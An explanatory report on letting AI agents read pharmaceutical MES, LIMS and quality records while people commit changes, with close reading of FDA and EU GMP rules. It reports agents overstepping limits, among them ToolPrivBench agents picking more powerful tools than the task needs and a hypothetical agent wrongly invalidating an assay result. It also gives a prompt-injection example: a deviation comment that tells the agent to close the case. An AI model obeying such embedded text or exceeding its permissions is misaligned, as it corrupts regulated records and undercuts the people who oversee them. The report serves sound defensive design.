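# Read-only access for AI agents to quality, manufacturing and laboratory systems, with writing left to people

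## The systems, the agents and the reason for separating reading from writing

Companies that make medicines must be able to show, often years later, how they made and tested each batch and what they did when something went wrong. Many keep this evidence in electronic systems. The rules that require it are called good manufacturing practice (GMP). They are part of a wider set of good-practice rules for manufacturing, laboratory and clinical work, which the industry calls GxP. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) enforces them in the United States.

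Manufacturers and their software suppliers have begun to connect AI agents to these systems. An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop, choosing and calling software tools to pursue a goal. An agent that can search ten years of records and draft a report saves people a lot of reading. Whether to let the same agent alter those records is a separate decision. Several designs now on offer let agents read and draft but allow only people to change the official record.

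### Three systems and what each one holds

A system of record holds the copy of a piece of data that an organisation treats as official. If another copy, such as one in a spreadsheet, report or data warehouse, differs from it, the official copy takes precedence. IBM's *What is a system of record?* gives the example of a car factory, where the production system is the system of record for each vehicle's progress along the line, even if the company also merges that data with personnel and IT data in a central store.

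A drug maker has several systems of record, each the official source for one kind of data. *GxP Data Lake and Analytics Platform*, from the software vendor SG Systems Global, describes a division most people in the industry would recognise, with one system for production, one for testing, and one for deviations and corrective action.

The manufacturing execution system (MES) enforces the master recipe, the approved template for making the product, during production. For each lot, it produces what the online reference Bioprocess Guide describes as a complete signed account of what was done, by whom and when. The laboratory information management system (LIMS) tracks samples through the laboratory and stores their test results. The electronic quality management system (eQMS) stores the records of quality events: deviation records, investigation reports, corrective action plans and later reviews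 of whether the action worked.

No single system holds all the information about a problem. A column in Bioprocess Online (2026) gives the example of a trend in deviations that becomes visible only when someone compares quality events with suppliers' notices of material changes. Agents are appealing here largely because they can make such comparisons, which are slow for people and require only read access.

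### From a failed test to a closed investigation

In this invented example, a laboratory assays a batch of tablets, which means it measures how much active ingredient they contain as a percentage of the amount on the label. The limits are 95.0 to 105.0%, and the result is 94.1%.

The industry calls this an out-of-specification result. FDA's *Investigating Out-of-Specification (OOS) Test Results for Pharmaceutical Production* (2022) recommends that the laboratory first check for its own errors. The analyst keeps the test preparations and tells the supervisor, who examines the raw data, calculations, instruments and reference standards. If there is clear evidence of a laboratory error, the laboratory invalidates the result and replaces it with the result of a retest, but it must keep the original data on file with an explanation.

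If the laboratory finds no such error, the quality unit conducts a full investigation. These are the people in the company with legal authority to approve or reject products, procedures and specifications. They review the production records, check whether the problem has occurred before, consider batches already on the market and describe the corrective action. They then decide what happens to the batch.

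A failed assay is only one of the events that can start such a case. Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Agents for Regulated Process Automation*, also mention contaminated raw material and equipment that breaks down during production. They trace the general path through an eQMS:

1. Someone detects the problem, records it as a deviation and classifies its severity.
2. The site takes immediate action to contain it.
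3. Investigators look for the root cause.
4. They propose corrective and preventive actions (CAPA), and designated people approve them.
5. The site carries out the actions and checks that they worked.
6. The case closes, with its full history preserved.

An investigator can conclude very little from the number alone. In one of FDA's examples, the limits are 90.0 to 110.0% and the first result is 89.5%. Seven retests fall between 98.8 and 99.1%, the laboratory finds no error and the production history looks normal. After a thorough investigation, the quality unit might reasonably release the batch. In another example, a first result of 89% and retests of 90% and 91% average 90%, which would pass. But the retests tend to confirm the failure, so FDA considers it inappropriate to average them with the original result. The invented 94.1% could come from a laboratory error or a fault in the batch,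 or the investigation could end without finding a cause. Telling these apart requires evidence from all three systems and a judgement about that evidence.

### How an agent differs from a chatbot

A chatbot can draft an investigation from whatever a person pastes into it. *Pharma's Next AI Problem Is Authority* (Drapeau, 2026) contrasts this with an agent that retrieves the deviation, searches earlier investigations, finds the relevant procedures, develops possible causes, writes the draft, recommends a classification and routes the record to its next step. A company's inventory might list both as "AI supporting deviation investigations", although the agent takes part in the work and the chatbot only supplies text.

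To build an agent, a developer gives the model a list of functions and the form their inputs must take. To use one, the model produces a tool call, a structured request that names the function and supplies the inputs. "The model never runs anything on its own," according to Anthropic's *How tool use works*. Other software carries out or refuses the request and returns the result. The model then either makes another request or finishes.

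In the invented case, the agent would first request the assay result, and ordinary software would look it up in the LIMS and return 94.1% with the limits. The agent would then request the batch record from the MES and past investigations of similar failures from the eQMS in the same way. It would use these records to draft the investigation report.

Because separate software executes every request, a company can enforce permissions outside the model. If the agent has no function for changing a result, and the account behind its functions can only read, then an error in the model's reasoning cannot change the result. Prompt injection cannot change it either. In prompt injection, an agent treats text placed in the material it reads as an instruction. For example, a comment field in an old deviation record might contain an instruction to mark the case as closed. Instructing the model in its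 prompt never to alter records does not give the same assurance, because the model may not follow the instruction.

However, this assurance holds only to the extent that the executing software limits what the agent can do. Anthropic's documentation also covers general tools for running shell commands and controlling a browser. An agent with one of these tools and a stored password could do far more than its list of functions suggests. Some tools, including web search, run on Anthropic's servers, so requests to them don't pass through the customer's software before they are executed.

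### Why a wrong write costs more than a wrong answer

Suppose the agent misreads a dilution step and concludes that the 94.1% result was a laboratory error. If the agent can only read data and answer questions, an investigator checks its claim against the dilution record and rejects it, losing perhaps an hour. If the agent can also write to the LIMS and marks the result invalid, there are several consequences.

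Other people and systems rely on the entry. Part of a system of record's purpose is to spread updates, and IBM describes connections that send new data to every system that needs it. The quality unit may release the batch based on a retest that should never have replaced the first result. If a distributed batch of an approved product is then found to fail its specification, FDA's rules give the company three working days to report it.

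Correcting official records is also awkward by design. They carry an audit trail, a protected, time-stamped log of who created, changed or deleted a record and what the change was. Under Part 11 of Title 21 in the Code of Federal Regulations (2003), the US rule on electronic records and signatures, changes "shall not obscure previously recorded information". The company can therefore correct a wrong entry, but both the entry and its correction remain for an inspector to find. Rombach and colleagues write that in high-risk regulated processes, a violation detected after it has occurred is itself a regulatory finding. On that view, a monitor that catches a bad write even a minute later does not prevent a finding.

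The difference in harm between a wrong answer and a wrong record is easy to overstate. Drapeau imagines an agent that searches ten years of deviations and returns five relevant ones but leaves out a sixth that mattered most. A reviewer can assess those five competently and still sign a wrong report, which turns the wrong answer into a wrong record with a person's name on it. The difference therefore depends on how well somebody checks the agent's answer before it enters a record. It also depends on the record, since a misfiled tag on an attachment is far less serious than an invalidated assay. The case for letting agents write within limits starts from this difference in severity.

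### The principle

The design principle has three parts. The agent reads and drafts. Tested middleware carries any write-back. An authorised person commits.

Middleware is software between the agent and the systems of record that checks, limits, logs and forwards each request. Write-back is the transfer of the agent's prepared content into a system of record. With write staging, the middleware holds the proposed change as a provisional record, so write-back alone does not make it official. A separate step, the commit, makes it part of the official record. Throughout, people keep write authority, which is the right to create, change, approve or delete an official record.

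"Tested" here means validated. Validation is documented evidence that a computerised system does what its intended use requires, kept up to date through every change. Under Part 11, it must cover accuracy, reliability, consistent performance and the ability to detect invalid or altered records. If the commit needs a signature, the person signs electronically, and the software binds the signature to one record and one person, with a stated meaning such as review or approval. An audit trail will show that this person committed the change, but usually not which records the agent read or passed over while drafting it. To capture that, a company needs decision provenance, a record of the inputs, tool calls and intermediate steps that led to an output.

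In the tablet example, the agent can read the LIMS result, the MES batch record and past investigations in the eQMS. The middleware passes the agent's draft to the eQMS as a provisional record. An investigator corrects and signs it, someone else approves any corrective action, and the quality unit decides what to do with the batch. The 94.1% result stays in the LIMS as the laboratory entered it unless someone with the authority to invalidate it does so.

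Versions of the principle already appear in products and proposals, with varying strictness. IntuitionLabs' *Werum PAS-X AI Integration & MCP Agents*, a vendor's description of agents for one widely sold MES, describes a setup with no write-back. The agent drafts text, and a person submits it through the system's normal screens under their own signature. The column in Bioprocess Online describes a coordinating agent that directs five specialised agents, all with read-only connections to company systems. *Benchmarking Local LLMs for Natural-Language-to-SQL Querying in Biopharmaceutical Manufacturing* (2026) derives similar requirements for models that write database queries: read-only access, complete query logs and validation of each generated query by a person or another system before it runs.

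In *Autonomy Without Architecture*, a post on the International Society for Pharmaceutical Engineering's blog, Acharya makes limited write access the default and says that Part 11 prevents agents from finalising changes to validated systems without an authorised signature. This overstates Part 11, which governs how electronic signatures must work, while other regulations mostly determine which records need one.

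The idea also appears outside medicines. *Toward FAIR and AI-Ready Data* (2026), an assessment of a physics experiment at the Jefferson Lab in Virginia, found no interface through which agents could safely query the experiment's metadata or propose updates to it, and recommended building one that gives agents their own identities with limited scope.

These are all designs or recommendations from people working separately on the problem. Their similar answers are some evidence that the approach is sensible, but none of these sources compares error rates with and without the restriction.

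### Two older practices

The principle borrows from quality management and from computing. Quality systems have long separated duties so that nobody approves their own work. In the process that Rombach and colleagues describe, the person who investigates a deviation cannot approve the resulting corrective action. Drapeau adds that a machine operator may understand why a batch should be rejected but have no authority to reject it.

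In 1987 David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney applied the practice to computer security. They argued that the field had concentrated on keeping secrets, to suit the military, and had neglected businesses' need for data they could trust. NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* describes their proposed policy as based on separation of duties, audit trails and "well-formed transactions", which let users change data only through procedures that keep it consistent. Middleware that accepts only a few defined kinds of draft serves much the same purpose.

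Computing contributed the principle of least privilege, which gives a user or program only the permissions its task needs. Jerome Saltzer stated it in 1974 as "the least amount of privilege necessary to complete the job" (quoted in lecture slides by Seamons, 2017). A year later, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder used the contrast between reading and writing to illustrate the word "permission". Their glossary also defines a "prescript", a rule that someone must follow before gaining access and that allows for human judgement. The term did not catch on, but it describes the commit step fairly well.

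Least privilege alone would not produce this design, because an agent whose task includes filing a report needs permission to file it. Separation of duties stops the author of the draft from also making it official. This principle is harder to apply to software than least privilege, because it assumes that the second party can notice what the first one missed. Drapeau doubts that a second agent would qualify as a reviewer of the first if both depend on the same underlying model or the same data, since they may miss the same errors. Current GMP rules prescribe no separation of duties specific to agents, and Drapeau presents the extension as an inference from existing principles.

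## What the rules require of records, access and approval

The two main US regulations on drug makers' records do not mention AI agents or specifically forbid them to write to official records. They reserve certain acts for people, such as signing a record or approving a specification, and one passage on computer systems restricts who may institute changes to records. European regulators went further in a draft that would keep language models out of critical manufacturing uses, but they are now reconsidering that position.

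### How Part 11 depends on other rules

Part 211 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Current Good Manufacturing Practice for Finished Pharmaceuticals* (eCFR, 1978), specifies which records a drug maker must keep and which of them need approval. Part 11, *Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures* (eCFR, 1997), sets the conditions under which FDA accepts electronic records and signatures in place of paper ones.

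Part 11 applies to electronic records that companies keep "under any records requirements set forth in agency regulations". The industry calls those other regulations predicate rules. One of them, section 211.186, requires one person to prepare, date and sign the master production record, which holds the master recipe, and a second person to check and sign it independently. It specifies a full handwritten signature, but section 11.1 lets an electronic signature count as a handwritten one if it meets Part 11's conditions. Part 11 does not add a signature requirement where no predicate rule has one.

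Part 11 requires a company to limit access to authorised individuals. The company must also use "authority checks" to confirm that an individual may sign a record, alter it or perform the operation at hand. Where appropriate, other checks must enforce the order of steps, so that nobody can approve an investigation before someone has written it. The computer must generate the audit trail, and the company must keep it at least as long as the record and make it available to FDA.

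Each signature must be bound to one person and one record. The company must verify the signer's identity beforehand, and nobody else may use the signature. A signature that does not rely on biometrics needs at least two components, such as a user name and a password. The signed record must show the signer's printed name, the date and time, and the signature's meaning. The company also needs written policies that hold people accountable for actions under their signatures.

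A person who signs several records in one continuous session needs both signature components only for the first. After that, the password alone can be enough. Part 11 also doesn't specify how carefully anyone must read a record before signing it, so a reviewer could sign a queue of agent drafts quickly without breaching the rule.

The requirements above are for what Part 11 calls a closed system, in which the people responsible for the records also control access. An open system may need further measures, such as encryption, depending on the circumstances. A company that sends records to a vendor's hosted model should determine whether its system is open or closed. According to IntuitionLabs' *21 CFR Part 11* (2025), a vendor's guide, FDA exercises enforcement discretion over some provisions on validation, audit trails, record retention and copying, but not over predicate rules.

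### Which records need a person's approval

Section 211.22, in eCFR's *Responsibilities of quality control unit*, is the source of the quality unit's authority. It covers every procedure or specification that affects a product's identity, strength, quality or purity, and extends beyond finished products to components, containers, packaging and labels. The unit also has authority to review production records and make sure that someone has fully investigated any error. Other sections of Part 211 attach duties to particular records and decisions:

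| Record or decision | Section | What people must do |
|---|---|---|
| Production and process control procedures | 211.100(a) | The relevant departments draft, review and approve them, and the quality unit reviews and approves them |
| Specifications, sampling plans and test procedures | 211.160(a) | The relevant department drafts them, and the quality unit reviews and approves them |
| Master production record | 211.186(a) | One person prepares and signs it, and a second checks and signs it |
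| Completed batch record | 211.192 | The quality unit reviews and approves it before release |
| Reprocessing of a batch that fails its specification | 211.115(b) | The quality unit reviews and approves it |
| Equipment cleaning and maintenance log | 211.182 | Those who do and double-check the work sign or initial the log. If automated equipment does the work, only the person who verifies it signs |

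Much of what an eQMS holds is not in this table. Part 211 requires a company to record and justify any deviation from its written production procedures, but it does not require a signature on the deviation's severity class, its due date or the tags on its attachments. A company may add such approvals in its own procedures, and section 211.22 requires it to follow the written procedures that apply to the quality unit. An agent that reclassified a deviation could therefore put the company in breach without changing any record for which the regulation itself requires approval.

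The investigation of the failed tablet assay is an intermediate case. Section 211.192 requires a thorough investigation and a written record with conclusions and follow-up, but does not specify who signs that record. Section 211.188 makes the investigation part of the batch record, which the quality unit must review and approve before release. That approval has to cover the investigation record even if an agent drafted all of it. Section 211.194 requires laboratory records to include complete data from each test, so the 94.1% result has to stay on file.

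### Whether Part 11 bars an agent from finalising a change

The best support for Acharya's claim that Part 11 bars an agent from altering records unless an authorised person signs is the authority check, which allows "only authorized individuals" to alter a record. Part 11 does not define "individual", but the term plainly refers to human beings, since the individuals it describes have identities that a company can verify and handwritten signatures that an electronic one can replace, and an agent has neither.

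Taken strictly, however, this reading would also stop a laboratory balance from sending a weight to the LIMS unless somebody approved each transfer, and such interfaces are routine. Part 11 provides for checks on the source of data input, and Part 211 expressly allows computers to perform manufacturing functions. It seems more natural to read the authority check as a duty to keep authorised people in control of what can alter records, including any software they connect. On that reading, an agent's write is not in itself a breach. The wording does not settle the matter, and a cautious company could reasonably prefer the strict reading.

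The rules on signing are much clearer. Section 11.200 of Part 11 requires that only the genuine owner of an electronic signature use it. Letting an agent sign with an investigator's stored user name and password would be hard to reconcile with that requirement, even if the investigator had agreed. Part 11's definition of an electronic signature leaves a little room to argue otherwise, because it covers a signature "executed, adopted, or authorized by an individual" to stand in for their handwritten one, and "authorized" could be read to let a person have software apply it for them.

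The claim therefore holds where a predicate rule requires a signature. For example, an agent cannot finalise a master production record. Part 11 doesn't cover whether an agent may correct a due date, so a company has to look elsewhere for the answer.

### The stricter rule in section 211.68

Section 211.68, *Automatic, mechanical, and electronic equipment*, in the eCFR better supports leaving writes to people. It requires a company to control its computer systems so that changes in master production records "or other records are instituted only by authorized personnel". "Other records" is broad enough to cover test results and deviations, and "personnel" ordinarily means people. If an agent changed a stored result without anyone deciding on the change, the company would struggle to show that authorised personnel had instituted it.

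One reply is that people can institute a change in advance, for example by approving a rule under which the agent fills in a missing equipment number from the MES. Nothing in the section excludes this, and conventional software often works this way. But people who approve a fixed rule know what the software will do with each input, whereas they know only roughly what a language model will do with the same task. The argument is therefore weaker for agents, and weaker still for more open-ended tasks. A provisional draft is less of a problem because the official record has not yet changed.

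The same section requires companies to check a computer system's inputs and outputs for accuracy. How much and how often they check should depend on the system's complexity and reliability. A language model is complex, and its reliability on a new task is unknown, which favours checking every output at first. The section sets no fixed rate, so a company with good evidence could later argue for fewer checks.

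Section 211.68 also comes closest, among these rules, to letting machines replace people. Some operations normally need one person to act and another to check, including weighing components, adding them to a batch, calculating yields and cleaning equipment. Automated equipment can meet that requirement if one person checks that it performed the operation properly. This provision does not cover the two signatures on a master production record or any approval by the quality unit. It long predates AI agents and mostly concerns work on the production floor, so it is only an analogy. Still, FDA named the operations that could be automated and kept one person in each, much as a cautious company might list the writes it permits.

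Practitioners often state the position more strongly than the regulations do. Drapeau (2026), in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, argues that a person and a model can share work but not a signature, which follows closely from Part 11. The broader principle that a person should commit every change, however trivial, is an inference that fits section 211.68 well but appears in neither Part 11 nor Part 211.

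### FDA's warning letter to Purolea

FDA has applied the quality unit's duties to documents that AI wrote. *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), a warning letter dated 2 April, followed an October 2025 inspection of a homeopathic drug maker in Livonia, Michigan. The company told inspectors that it used AI agents to help it comply with FDA's rules. It had used AI to create product specifications, procedures and master production or control records.

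The inspectors found that Purolea had distributed products without process validation, which establishes that a manufacturing process reliably yields a product of the intended quality. When they pointed this out, the company said it had not known of the requirement because its AI agent had never mentioned it.

FDA cited section 211.22(c) for the failure to review the AI-generated documents and section 211.100 for the missing process validation. Inspectors also saw insects and filth in the facility, and the company had released products without microbiological testing. The company has since stopped making drugs.

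If Purolea resumes production and uses AI for GMP work, FDA requires "an authorized human representative" of the quality unit to review and clear "any output or recommendations from an AI agent". FDA bases this on section 501(a)(2)(B) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, under which a drug is adulterated if its manufacture does not conform to GMP, and again cites sections 211.22 and 211.100. Section 211.22 does not use the word "human", so the letter makes explicit a requirement that the regulation only implies.

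The scope of this demand is uncertain. Taken literally, "any output" would cover a list of search results as well as a finished specification. However, FDA's examples are procedures and specifications, and a warning letter addresses one company's violations without amending the regulation. Treating the wording as a general rule for every query would be a mistake, though ignoring it would be risky.

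The letter is more permissive about drafting. FDA wrote that a company using AI "as an aid in document creation" must review the result. It did not object that sections 211.100 and 211.160 assign drafting to a company's departments, though a strict reader might argue that an agent is not a department. Kalie Richardson, a lawyer interviewed in *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing* (Eglovitch, 2026), also thought that FDA objected to the lack of review and the inaccurate documents rather than to drafting with AI.

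The case has limited relevance to agents with access to systems. The letter describes no connection to an MES, LIMS or eQMS, and cites neither Part 11 nor section 211.68. Richardson guessed that the company had used an ordinary off-the-shelf tool. FDA calls it an agent, but it may have been closer to a chatbot that produced text on request. The letter is therefore good evidence that FDA expects competent people to clear AI-written GMP documents, but weak evidence about which software may carry a cleared document into a record. Review also depends on what the reviewer knows, because someone who had never heard of process validation would not have noticed that it was missing.

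### Annex 11 in force and in draft

In the European Union, Annex 11 to the GMP guidelines covers computerised systems. The European Commission's *Stakeholders’ Consultation on EudraLex Volume 4*, which opened in July 2025 and has since closed, proposed a replacement for it and a new Annex 22 on AI. Inspectors working under the European Medicines Agency (EMA) drafted both with the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), through which regulators in and beyond Europe align their standards. The 2011 version of Annex 11 applies until a final text replaces it, and the draft replacement shows only what inspectors may expect later.

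According to *Annex 11 2011 Version vs. Annex 11 2025 Draft Version*, a comparison by the consultancy ProPharma, the 2011 text requires companies to record when they create, change or cancel access, but does not mention shared accounts or encryption. The 2025 draft covers both.

Clause 10.2 of PIC/S's draft *Annex 11* covers critical data that people routinely move from one system to another. Companies should use validated interfaces for this where possible, and if they transcribe the data by hand, they need effective measures to protect it. This complicates the simplest design, in which the agent drafts text and a person retypes or pastes it. A pasted paragraph of reasoning may not count as critical data, but a batch number or an assay result probably does. Tested middleware therefore fits the clause better for writing to official records, and a person can still approve what it transfers.

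Clause 11.1 requires unique, personal accounts. It treats shared accounts as a violation of data integrity unless they are read-only, so that users can change neither data nor settings. Several agents could therefore share a read-only account, but sharing an account with write access would be a violation. It is unclear how the clause applies to software, since the draft's glossary defines a user as an individual at a regulated company. Clause 11.10 adds least privilege, again written for users, who should have only the access their "job function" requires. Its separation of duties means that people involved in GMP activities should not have administrative privileges, which is narrower than the principle that authors should not approve their own work.

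The audit trail provisions have a similar gap. Under the draft, systems should log who made a change, the old and new values, when it happened and why. Nobody should be able to edit the log, and only an administrator uninvolved in GMP work should be able to switch it off. People who took no part in the activity should review the entries, normally before batch release. But clause 12.1 refers to "all manual user interactions", and an agent's write through an interface isn't manual, nor is the agent a user under the glossary's definition. A company that logged only what this clause lists could have a much poorer record of changes by agents than of changes by people. The draft's general principles on data integrity would still apply, but they are much less detailed.

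The draft's rules on signatures resemble Part 11's and likewise apply only where GMP requires a signature. A signer must authenticate again at the moment of signing, so an agent working in a person's open session would have no valid way to sign. The system must also link the signature permanently to the record. It must either prevent later changes or clearly show a changed record as unsigned, so an agent could not edit an approved report without visibly voiding the approval.

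The security section covers network segmentation, strict firewall rules, timely patching, encrypted remote connections and regular penetration testing of critical systems that face the internet. These measures would limit what an intruder could reach, but they do little against prompt injection through a record the agent has permission to read.

Clause 2.3 of the draft would let companies use alternative practices if they have proved that these give the same or a higher level of control. Under clause 2.8, which would also apply to an agent, replacing a manual operation with a system should not increase the overall risk of the process.

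### Draft Annex 22 and its uncertain exclusion

PIC/S's new *Annex 22* would restrict agents much more directly. It covers AI models in critical applications, which are uses that directly affect the safety of patients, the quality of the product or the integrity of data. It accepts only models that do not change during use and always give the same output for the same input. It excludes generative AI and large language models, which "should not be used in critical GMP applications". For non-critical uses, qualified people must always be responsible for checking that the output is suitable.

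As Drapeau points out, the draft never uses the word "agent", but an agent built on a language model still falls under the exclusion because of that model. If the agent invalidated the 94.1% result by itself, that would surely be a critical use. Drafting the investigation for a person to correct is harder to classify. A company could argue that the person's review makes the agent's impact indirect. But the draft's clauses on models that inform human decisions are part of its rules for critical applications, so adding a reviewer does not automatically make a use non-critical. A search for similar past deviations is easier to justify as non-critical, though a missed record could still affect the outcome.

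The exclusion may be dropped. EMA received many comments on it, and Brendan Cuddy of EMA told Cell & Gene (2026) that they emphasised assessing risk by use case instead of classifying by technology alone. EMA held a workshop on the question on 30 June and 1 July 2026, with an open day for experts and a closed day for the drafting group. According to the event page, EMA's *Good manufacturing practice*, EMA asked the experts how reliably guardrails could prevent or contain fabricated data, and what human oversight would still be necessary with guardrails in place. It also asked whether there are critical decisions for which no combination of guardrails and oversight would be enough.

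These questions suggest that EMA is seriously considering conditions under which companies could use language models in critical work, but they do not commit it to allowing any such use. EMA could also permit a model to advise on a batch but not to change the record, since the draft's scope depends on how a company uses a model and has no separate category for write access.

EMA expected to publish Annex 22 in early 2027, according to the *Final Minutes* (2026) of a meeting on 16 June. The minutes give no date for the revised Annex 11. Drapeau reports that the inspectors' work plan aimed to give the Commission a final text of Annex 22 in the last quarter of 2026, which would fit that timetable. On 17 November, Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* (2026) still described the annex as a draft. A company designing an agent in December 2026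 therefore has to follow the 2011 Annex 11 while allowing for a stricter revision, and for an Annex 22 that could keep the exclusion or replace it with conditions.

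## Choosing which actions an agent may take

The rules reserve signatures and certain approvals for people, but they let the company decide who may take many smaller actions. The same agent might search old deviations, suggest a cause and change a due date, and the consequences of a mistake would differ for each. A company therefore has to set permissions for each action separately.

### Agency and autonomy

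*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) distinguishes agency, which is what an agent can do, from autonomy, which is how far it acts without a person. Each has five levels, and each agency level includes the ones below it. The right-hand column here applies the agency levels to the failed tablet assay.

| Agency level | What the agent can do | Tablet example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Model only | Reason about text that someone supplies | Summarise a deviation that an investigator pastes in |
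| 2. Internal | Use safe local tools that cannot reach other systems | Recalculate the assay from pasted raw data |
| 3. Read-only | Read external sources | Fetch the result from the LIMS and the batch record from the MES |
| 4. Reversible writes | Make changes that are cheap to undo | Create a provisional investigation report in the eQMS |
| 5. Committed writes | Make changes that are costly to undo | Mark the 94.1% result invalid |

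The autonomy levels come from earlier work by Feng and colleagues, who named each after the person's role. An operator commands every step. A collaborator passes a draft back and forth with the agent. A consultant confirms the direction of a plan that the agent leads. An approver lets the agent work but must agree before any consequential action. An observer monitors the agent and can step in.

Feng and colleagues treated the two scales as independent, and a designer can choose any combination, but Safin and Balta argue that only some combinations work. As an agent gains autonomy, people have fewer chances to correct its mistakes, so it will complete tasks reliably only if its tools are ones the model can handle alone. Regulation also limits the choice; the EU AI Act, for example, requires human oversight of high-risk uses.

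On this view, an agent is viable if it monitors records around the clock but can only read them, or if it updates official records but a person commands each update. An agent that updates official records around the clock on its own initiative would save the most work but is the hardest to justify.

Safin and Balta draw curves through the combinations they consider equally viable. A company can't use these curves to decide what an agent may do, because they are sketched without a formula or data, and the paper leaves turning them into usable thresholds to future work.

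The underlying argument is plausible, but it depends on the person present catching errors. Requiring approval doesn't make a committed write any safer if reviewers approve drafts without reading them. Safin and Balta also accept that a stronger model may safely work alone where a weaker one needed approval. The link between an agent's permitted actions and human approval should therefore loosen as models improve, though this won't relax the rules on who may sign a record.

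### When a write is reversible

The distinction between levels 4 and 5 matters most for this design. Safin and Balta treat reversibility as a property of the action, so a person's approval does not change it. Invalidating the assay result is just as hard to undo if a supervisor orders it.

People can disagree about whether an action is reversible. Safin and Balta, in one example, count emailing a document to the responsible department as reversible, partly because the recipient can notice a misdirected item. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives an email to a customer as an example of an irreversible action. Safin and Balta also count changes to editable fields as reversible, which is too generous for GMP records because they are awkward to correct.

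*Constraining the Commit Boundary* (2026), which concerns agents that decide whether records refer to the same person or thing, offers a stricter test of reversibility. A write counts as reversible only if it goes to an isolated staging area, has no effect on live data or the systems that use it, and is safe to discard. If there is any doubt about the isolation, the write counts as irreversible. A provisional investigation report would pass this test if nothing else in the eQMS relied on it, but would fail if creating it automatically notified a customer.

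### Six decision rights

Agency describes an agent's effect on systems, but an agent can also shape a decision without changing any record. Drapeau divides the work on a quality event into six decision rights:

- **Observe:** retrieve the deviations linked to a set of equipment.
- **Interpret:** identify a possible recurring failure among them.
- **Recommend:** propose opening a CAPA.
- **Decide:** classify the event against predefined categories.
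- **Execute:** open the CAPA and assign its actions.
- **Approve:** approve its closure, or decide what happens to a batch.

Read and write access do not match the agency levels one to one. Retrieving all the deviations for one machine is observation, and choosing the most relevant ones is interpretation, but both need only read access. A company that controls only write access would therefore not control which records the agent shows the investigator.

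Drapeau uses "authority envelope" for the actions an agent may take without further authorisation, as distinct from what it is technically able to do. An agent that a quality director starts should not inherit the director's permissions, because those reflect the director's training and accountability. A company also should not rely on the agent to leave unneeded permissions unused. Drapeau cites ToolPrivBench, a June 2026 test in which agents often chose a more powerful tool than the task needed, and did so more often after a temporary tool failure.

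### Setting permissions action by action

These ideas can be combined into a procedure similar to the "action authorization matrix" that *Accelerating Decision Velocity* (Langer and Vuolo, 2026) recommends for drug manufacturing. The matrix maps each agent action to a level of authority and an impact on GxP work.

1. **List the actions.** Each entry should name a verb, a kind of record and its status, such as "edit the text of a draft investigation". This works only if the agent has defined functions. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, warns that an agent operating a computer through its screen and browser can do anything a person could do there.
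2. **Identify the decision right.** An action that involves more than one should be split if possible. "Find similar deviations" could become a complete search followed by a ranking.
3. **Check who must do it.** If a regulation or the company's own procedure reserves the action for a person, the agent can prepare the material but go no further.
4. **Establish whether the company can undo it.** A write is reversible only if someone has shown that the draft is isolated.
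5. **Consider a plausible error.** The company should ask who would notice it, and whether they would notice before anyone relied on the record.
6. **Grant the lowest agency level that does the job, and choose the person's role.** *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) adds a useful constraint, which is that each permission should correspond to a credential the company can actually issue. Its designers rejected a general "internal search" permission because no single credential could enforce it.
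7. **Define when the agent must stop.** Langer and Vuolo suggest low confidence, high GxP impact and missing data as reasons to hand the work to a person.

An agent should not be able to change its own permissions, whatever the result. The agents in *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a system for running scientific workflows, can edit files in a user's project without asking, but they need approval to write elsewhere in the user's home directory, partly because such a write could alter their own permission settings.

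The company should repeat the procedure when it adds a tool or replaces the model. If an agent gains the power to start workflows, its authority has changed, even if its name and users stay the same.

### Three policies compared

Most companies will want a default policy before they consider individual actions. The three main options are strict read-only access, drafts that a person commits, and direct writing within preset limits.

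Under **strict read-only access**, the agent cannot write to any system of record, and a person enters whatever is worth keeping. This stops the agent from changing records even if the model misbehaves or a reviewer is inattentive. It also makes high autonomy easier to accept. For example, an agent could compare each new deviation with ten years of old ones overnight without anyone approving each query. *PegasusAI Studio* lets read-only actions proceed without approval to keep diagnosis fast.

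Under a read-only policy, people must retype or paste the agent's work, which takes time and introduces errors. Reading also carries risk. *Dynamic Capability Scoping* separates read from write permissions because reading mainly creates a risk that data will leak, while writing can make lasting changes or let an agent impersonate someone. The fictional company in its dataset never lets agents write to databases.

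Under **drafts with human commit**, the investigator doesn't have to retype the agent's text and can spend that time checking whether the conclusion is right. This policy is also consistent with the Purolea letter, in which FDA accepted AI-assisted drafting.

Acharya argues that requiring human approval for every action removes the business case for automation, while a single sign-off at the end misses errors that build up along the way. Either problem can occur when the agent writes drafts and a person commits them. A company can reduce the second problem by adding a fixed checkpoint, such as having the investigator confirm the list of past deviations before the agent starts writing. This check takes a few minutes and happens early enough to change the result.

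The argument for **direct writing within limits** is that people's attention is scarce. An investigator who must approve forty corrected tags a day has less time to find root causes and may start approving corrections without reading them. Conventional software already writes to records under rules that people approved in advance, and an agent with tight enough limits might do the same.

Acharya proposes three risk tiers:

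- **Low risk:** for tasks such as formatting documents and sorting metadata, the agent acts and people review a random sample each week.
- **Medium risk:** for tasks such as reconciling data between departments, a person steps in if the agent's confidence score falls below 95% or a rule is broken.
- **High risk:** for regulatory submissions, patient safety data and changes to GxP systems, nothing happens until a person signs, however confident the agent is.

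Acharya proposes these tiers in an opinion post and reports no test of them. The 95% threshold is meaningful only if a company has checked that outputs with that score are right about 95% of the time. It is also unclear how much direct writing the tiers would allow. If "GxP system changes" includes changes to the records in those systems, an agent could write almost nothing to an eQMS, MES or LIMS without a signature. If it covers only the software and its settings, correcting a tag on a deviation might count as low risk.

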